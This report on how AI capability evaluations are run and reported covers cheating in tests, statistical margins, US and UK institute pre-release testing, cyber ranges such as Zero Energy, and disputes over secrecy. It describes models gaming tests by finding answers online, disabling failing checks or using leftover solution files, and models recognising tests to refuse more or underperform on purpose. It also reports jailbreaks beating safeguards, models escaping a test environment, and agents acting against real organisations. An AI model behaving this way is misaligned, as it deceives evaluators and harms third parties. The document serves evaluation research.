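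Models can also cheat. The network's examples include searching for the answers online, disabling software checks that the model's code fails, and finding a solution file that someone left in the test environment. It recommends cutting off internet access when the task doesn't need it, isolating the test environment, and using another AI model to scan the transcripts for cheating.

Cutting off the internet prevents the model from looking up answers, but it sometimes makes a test less realistic, since a real attacker would have access. If the threat profile includes internet access, it would be better to allow it and check every success for copied answers. A run where the model cheated is poor evidence of whether it can do the intended task, so the evaluator should report that run separately and, if possible, fix the loophole and repeat the run.

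In a cyber test, finding a loophole may be a sign of the capability that worries the evaluator. Containment therefore matters for safety as well as for accurate scores. PYMNTS refers to 2026 reports that OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The hardest problem to detect is a model that recognises a test and behaves differently because of it. It might refuse more often than in ordinary use, or do worse on purpose. The network recommends reporting how often a model mentions that it may be in a test, and discussing how this could affect the results. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, and researchers don't yet have a reliable way to measure that. Comparing results with and without obvious cues would help, but if the results don't change, the model may have noticed other cues.

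### Working out the margin of error

The third stage, reporting, begins with estimating the uncertainty in a score. DualChem's top score was 67% on 600 questions, so its standard error is √(0.67 × 0.33 / 600), or about 1.9 percentage points. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 3.8 points either way, or roughly 63% to 71%. This assumes that the model answered each question once and that each answer was either right or wrong. The highest of 30 scores is also likely to include some luck, so the model would probably score slightly lower on new questions.

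Suppose a rival model scores 64%. The overlap between the two intervals doesn't settle whether the models differ, because both answered the same questions. If the leader got 39 questions right that the rival missed, and the rival got 21 right that the leader missed, the 3-point lead would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points. Treating the scores as independent samples would give a margin of 5.4 points and hide a real difference.

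The meaning of the margin of error depends on what the evaluator wants to know. *New Report*, NIST's summary of its February 2026 publication NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalised accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the questions in the test. Generalised accuracy is how well it would do on the wider class of similar questions, which is usually what people care about. Generalised accuracy is less certain because a different selection of questions could have been easier or harder.

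Take a model that always gets 50% of the questions right, always gets 16% wrong, and has an even chance on the remaining 34%. Its expected score is 67%. The margins on 600 questions would be:

| Times the model answers each question | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ±2.3 points | ±3.8 points |
| 10 | ±0.7 points | ±3.0 points |

With one answer per question, the usual formula gives the right margin of error for accuracy on the wider class of questions, but too large a margin for accuracy on the benchmark itself. Repeating the questions removes most of the randomness in the model's answers, but it can't correct for an unrepresentative selection of questions. Even with unlimited repeats, the margin for the wider class would stay at about 3 points. To reduce it further, the evaluator would need more questions or a statistical model with stronger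 assumptions.

NIST proposes generalised linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but not in AI evaluation. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty, and the difficulties follow a bell curve. (The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong.) If the average difficulty is zero, an AI model with an ability of 0.7 has about a 67% chance of answering an average question correctly, 43% for a question one unit harder and 85% for one a unit easier.

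NIST tried the method on 22 language models and three benchmarks. When the method's assumptions held, it gave estimates of generalised accuracy similar to those from the usual average, with narrower margins of error. It also showed patterns that an average does not. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the chemistry questions were especially hard for the models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions the models would miss.

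The method can also separate inconsistency on a single question from differences between questions. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. They were more consistent on individual table questions than on individual logic questions, but the table questions differed more from one another. For DualChem, this analysis could flag faulty questions. It could also show whether a model reliably knows some areas of chemistry or just guesses well across all of them.

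All of this assumes that the 600 questions are reasonably representative of the wider class. Experts chose them, so they are not a random sample, and no formula can correct for that. Even if the margin is narrow, the questions may not be relevant to a real attack.

### Reporting and comparing results

CAISI's draft recommends reporting uncertainty, sharing details of the test, considering whether to publish results for individual questions, and limiting claims to what the test supports. For DualChem, a suitable claim would be that the best of about 30 models answered 67% of 600 dual-use chemistry questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 63% to 71%. The report should also give the model version, reasoning effort, number of attempts, grading method, treatment of refusals and state of the safeguards. It should not conclude from the score alone that the model can help someone make a chemical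 weapon.

The draft also describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice, but the Princeton researchers want NIST to treat it as a requirement for any serious safety evaluation. In their own customer-service tests, they learned from the transcripts that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations, which they could not have seen from the final scores. For chemical and biological tests, giving vetted reviewers access is probably better than publishing everything.

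Developers' published scores are often hard to compare. Leaderboards, company blogs and reports on new models use incompatible formats and often omit needed details. Two laboratories may use the same benchmark but choose different questions, prompts or graders, or one may test its model with safeguards and the other without.

The way they count attempts can matter even more. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each problem on any one try, and makes nine independent tries. Its average score is 20%. If one success in nine is enough, the score is 87%, and if the model must succeed at least five times, the score is 2%. Any of these can be the right measure. The 87% fits an attacker who can try repeatedly and easily tell when an attempt has worked, while the 2% is closer to what matters when failures have serious consequences. But a reader who sees 87% from one laboratory and 20% from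 another can't tell which model is better without knowing how each laboratory counted. The safest way to compare the two models is to run both again under the same protocol.

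## Testing real models for governments

A government needs the developer's cooperation to test a model before its release, and in the United States and Britain that cooperation is voluntary. The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), which became CAISI in 2025, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, also works with both companies and has since announced partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In April 2024 the two institutes agreed to test models jointly and share access to them.

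In a typical test, the developer gives the evaluators a pre-release version of the model for a limited time. The evaluators choose which domains to cover and run the same tests on models that are already public to get a rough idea of the marginal risk from the new model. They send their findings to the developer before release, and the results may or may not be made public later.

### The first joint tests

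The first joint test covered an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) ran separate but coordinated tests of biology, cyber skills, software and AI development, and safeguards. They compared the model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o. Staff ran practice tasks, read the results and fixed problems with the prompts and tools before running the full set. Anthropic released the model on 22 October 2024, and the institutes published their technical report four weeks later.

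US AISI and UK AISI tested OpenAI's o1 in much the same way but did not test its safeguards. Specialists from the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) read transcripts of the cyber tests and gave opinions on how realistic the tasks were and what the model's strengths might mean for real attacks (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024).

The table gives the main cyber results. A task counts as solved if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts.

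| Test | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public capture-the-flag challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: tasks at the level of a technical non-expert | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: tasks at the level of a cybersecurity apprentice | 36% | 29% | 46% | 46% |

Some of these gaps are very small. On the US challenges, Claude solved 13 and the best comparison model solved 14. The Claude test had only 14 apprentice-level tasks, so 36% against 29% is five tasks against four. Neither result is good evidence that one model was better than the other.

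The o1 results are harder to interpret, because the model did best on the US challenges but fell behind on the easier British tasks. The version the institutes tested had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The evaluators adapted their software to help the model recover from errors, but warned that a version better suited to using tools might score higher. The British result may therefore understate what o1 could do.

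The comparison with humans was more reassuring at the time, because none of the four models in the Claude test solved any US challenge that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. British testers also gave Claude hints on some tasks it had failed, to see how much help it needed. On one of the hardest, it found two of the three weaknesses but could not complete the central part even with more hints.

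In biology, US AISI used multiple-choice questions about practical research. Claude did worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and figures, and about as well on tables. It did slightly better than the experts on DNA and protein sequences, but only when it had software tools, so a test without tools would have underrated it. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings.

The shorter summary, US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, reports that publicly available jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around safeguards, worked in most cases when the US team tested them. The UK team could also routinely get past the safeguards. Both institutes said these results were consistent with earlier research on other AI systems.

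The institutes' two technical reports both state that readers should not take the results as a sign that a model is safe or suitable for release. The evaluators had little time and spent far less on each task than it would have cost to hire a human expert, so real users might get better performance from the models.

Each attempt at a US cyber challenge ended after 100 messages. Halving that limit lowered Claude's success rate by less than 1%, which US AISI and UK AISI took as a hint that a higher limit would have made only a modest difference. In 2026, however, UK AISI found that letting agents use more computing power changed the agents' measured capability, and even how fast the best models seemed to be improving. Evaluators who kept the 2024 limits would now probably miss much of what a strong model can do.

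### Chinese models

Evaluators don't need a developer's permission to test a model that is already public. CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models, including DeepSeek V3.1 and Kimi K2 Thinking. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time, but only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 and still behind the leading US models.

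That evaluation covered cyber skills, software engineering, scientific knowledge and mathematics. Only the cyber tests directly measure a harmful capability. The rest mostly show how China is doing in the competition to build better models. That is useful for a government to know, but it doesn't answer the question NIST set in 2023.

The joint assessment of Moonshot's next major model, Kimi K3, was much closer to that question. Moonshot released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights, the numbers needed to run a copy, by 27 July. Once the weights were public, neither Moonshot nor any government could withdraw the model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July.

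The institutes used two main tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model gets in turning 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser into working attacks. The second, "The Last Ones", is a cyber range, a simulated network for practising attacks. It has about 20 computers and 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it.

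| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | Significantly higher |
| Flaws exploited to the most severe level, out of 41 | Not stated | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 was clearly better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model the month before, but well behind the best US models.

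The average does not show that Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten attempts. With so few attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. If that rate is 10% and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries ten times has a 65% chance of at least one success. The institutes concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

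They also listed several limits. The range had no active defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route its designers had put there on purpose. The estimate of Kimi K3's overall cyber ability came only from ExploitBench, which covers one kind of task in one piece of software.

For someone without special access, the practical gap between the models may be smaller than the scores suggest. The institutes tested the US models with safeguards off to measure their full ability, but the public versions have safeguards on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

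In a separate study, UK AISI tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, its candidates for the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks. It reported that they performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If that pattern holds, defenders have roughly half a year after a dangerous cyber capability first appears in a closed model before it appears in one that anyone can download.

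### Zero Energy

UK AISI has had to replace its tests quickly. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts, according to UK AISI. By July, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, and the best of them succeeded in seven of ten attempts.

UK AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. The network has stronger protections than The Last Ones and no planted way in. The model was told only to gain administrative control of the research systems.

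Two OpenAI models solved the range in every completed run, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the numbers:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
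| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | n/a | n/a |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs, which makes a true success rate below about 74% unlikely but doesn't prove that it would always succeed. UK AISI also saw the models form hypotheses, test them and build their own tools, which no model had done in the institute's earlier ranges.

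*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) draws on the technical report to describe important limits of the result. First, the network's computers had automated protection, but no security team watched for intruders, and neither people nor AI systems responded to the attack. A median run took 15 hours or more, which might have given a competent team time to notice and cut off the attacker. The test therefore can't show how often the models would succeed against an organisation that monitors its network well, though this limit matters less for the many organisations that don't.

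The second is a mistake in the network's configuration that let the models reach protected internal systems without first compromising the outward-facing computers. They skipped a stage that UK AISI had meant them to complete, so the test is weak evidence that they could break in from outside. It is much better evidence of what they could do once they could reach the internal systems. The error probably doesn't explain why the newer models beat GPT-5.6 Sol, assuming that all three faced the same network.

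The test differed from real life in other ways. The evaluators turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it worked poorly in the simulation, and the software lacked the most recent security updates. The network was small and had no cloud services or real users. UK AISI disabled the models' own safeguards, so ordinary users should not expect the same results.

The results may also understate what the models can do, because better supporting software, a larger budget or a skilled human operator could improve their performance. UK AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

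Testing models this capable is risky. In 2026, UK AISI disclosed that AI agents in a routine cyber evaluation had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It has since tightened the security of its test systems, but says some of this work is unfinished.

### How results reach decisions

A test result can influence the developer, the government and the organisations that might be attacked. Zero Energy had some effect on all three.

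OpenAI's safety policy sets a "Critical" risk threshold for cyber capability, which a model can reach by meeting either of two criteria. It can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. Zero Energy is most relevant to the second criterion, and UK AISI said that its results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached the threshold.

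UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI still launched the model later that month, with safeguards and a Critical rating. The public learned of the British result about two weeks after the launch. The NCSC then urged organisations to reassess their defences, which is probably the British government's most direct public use of the result.

In November 2024, US AISI set up the first formal channel to the US security agencies, an interagency taskforce called Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). Its purpose was to coordinate testing with the departments of defence, energy, homeland security and health. The NSA and CISA, whose specialists read the o1 transcripts, took part. Through the taskforce, the agencies could contribute expertise and see results, but they had no power to block a release.

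Executive Order 14409 on cyber benchmarks, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gives test results a more definite role. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) explains that a small group of national security officials develops the classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The government gets 30-day access to such a model before the developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

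Thirty days is enough for automated tests that already exist. UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in four days, but it had already spent five months building the range it used. Thirty days is probably too short to design a new test of that kind, and certainly too short for most laboratory studies with human participants. The agencies will need to have their tests ready before they receive a model.

The White House completed the framework for these tests by its deadline in early August, according to an official cited in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026). The framework covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help someone make a biological weapon would not make a model a covered frontier model.

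CBS News reported in September that the government had still not published the framework. On 9 October, the Federation of American Scientists still described the assessment and the choice of trusted partners as internal government processes.

### The dispute over secrecy

One of the two main arguments for keeping tests secret is that developers could train their models on published tasks, a problem known as contamination. The two institutes accepted a version of this argument in 2024, when 32 of the 47 British cyber tasks were private. Claude did slightly worse on the private tasks than on the public ones. Contamination could explain the difference, but there were too few tasks to be sure.

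The other concern is that the tests or their results could help attackers. The Engineering Biology Research Consortium made this argument to NIST about biological and chemical datasets, and it also applies to cyber tests that reveal unknown flaws in real software. Executive Order 14409 goes further than either concern requires by making the threshold secret as well as the tasks. There is some logic to this, since a developer who knew the threshold could tune a model to score just below it.

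The argument against keeping the method secret is that outsiders can't check it. The Federation of American Scientists particularly objects to the NSA director both setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. Without review by outside experts, an error in the benchmark could go unnoticed. There are also no public criteria for trusted partners, so a company can't tell why the government accepted or rejected it.

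The Federation proposes keeping the benchmarks classified but having independent experts with security clearances assess them. It suggests federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already work with the security agencies and don't depend on AI developers for money. The agencies would still make the final decision, and NIST would publish the criteria for trusted partners. An extra assessor would add time and cost, but that seems well worth it to check a test that determines which models get government scrutiny.

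Zero Energy shows why such a check matters. Readers know about the setup error because UK AISI published it. Otherwise, they could easily have concluded that the models had broken through every layer of the network from outside. A similar error in a classified US benchmark might go unnoticed or be known only to the people who built it.

UK AISI's report also suggests that governments can safely disclose what they measured, how many attempts the model had, whether its safeguards were on, and what went wrong, while withholding the tasks and any details that would help an attacker. CAISI did much of this for Kimi K3 seven weeks after Trump signed the order, so the order has not stopped all public reporting. But Kimi K3 is a Chinese model that was already public. Publishing comparable results for American models that it examines before release would be a harder test of the government's openness.
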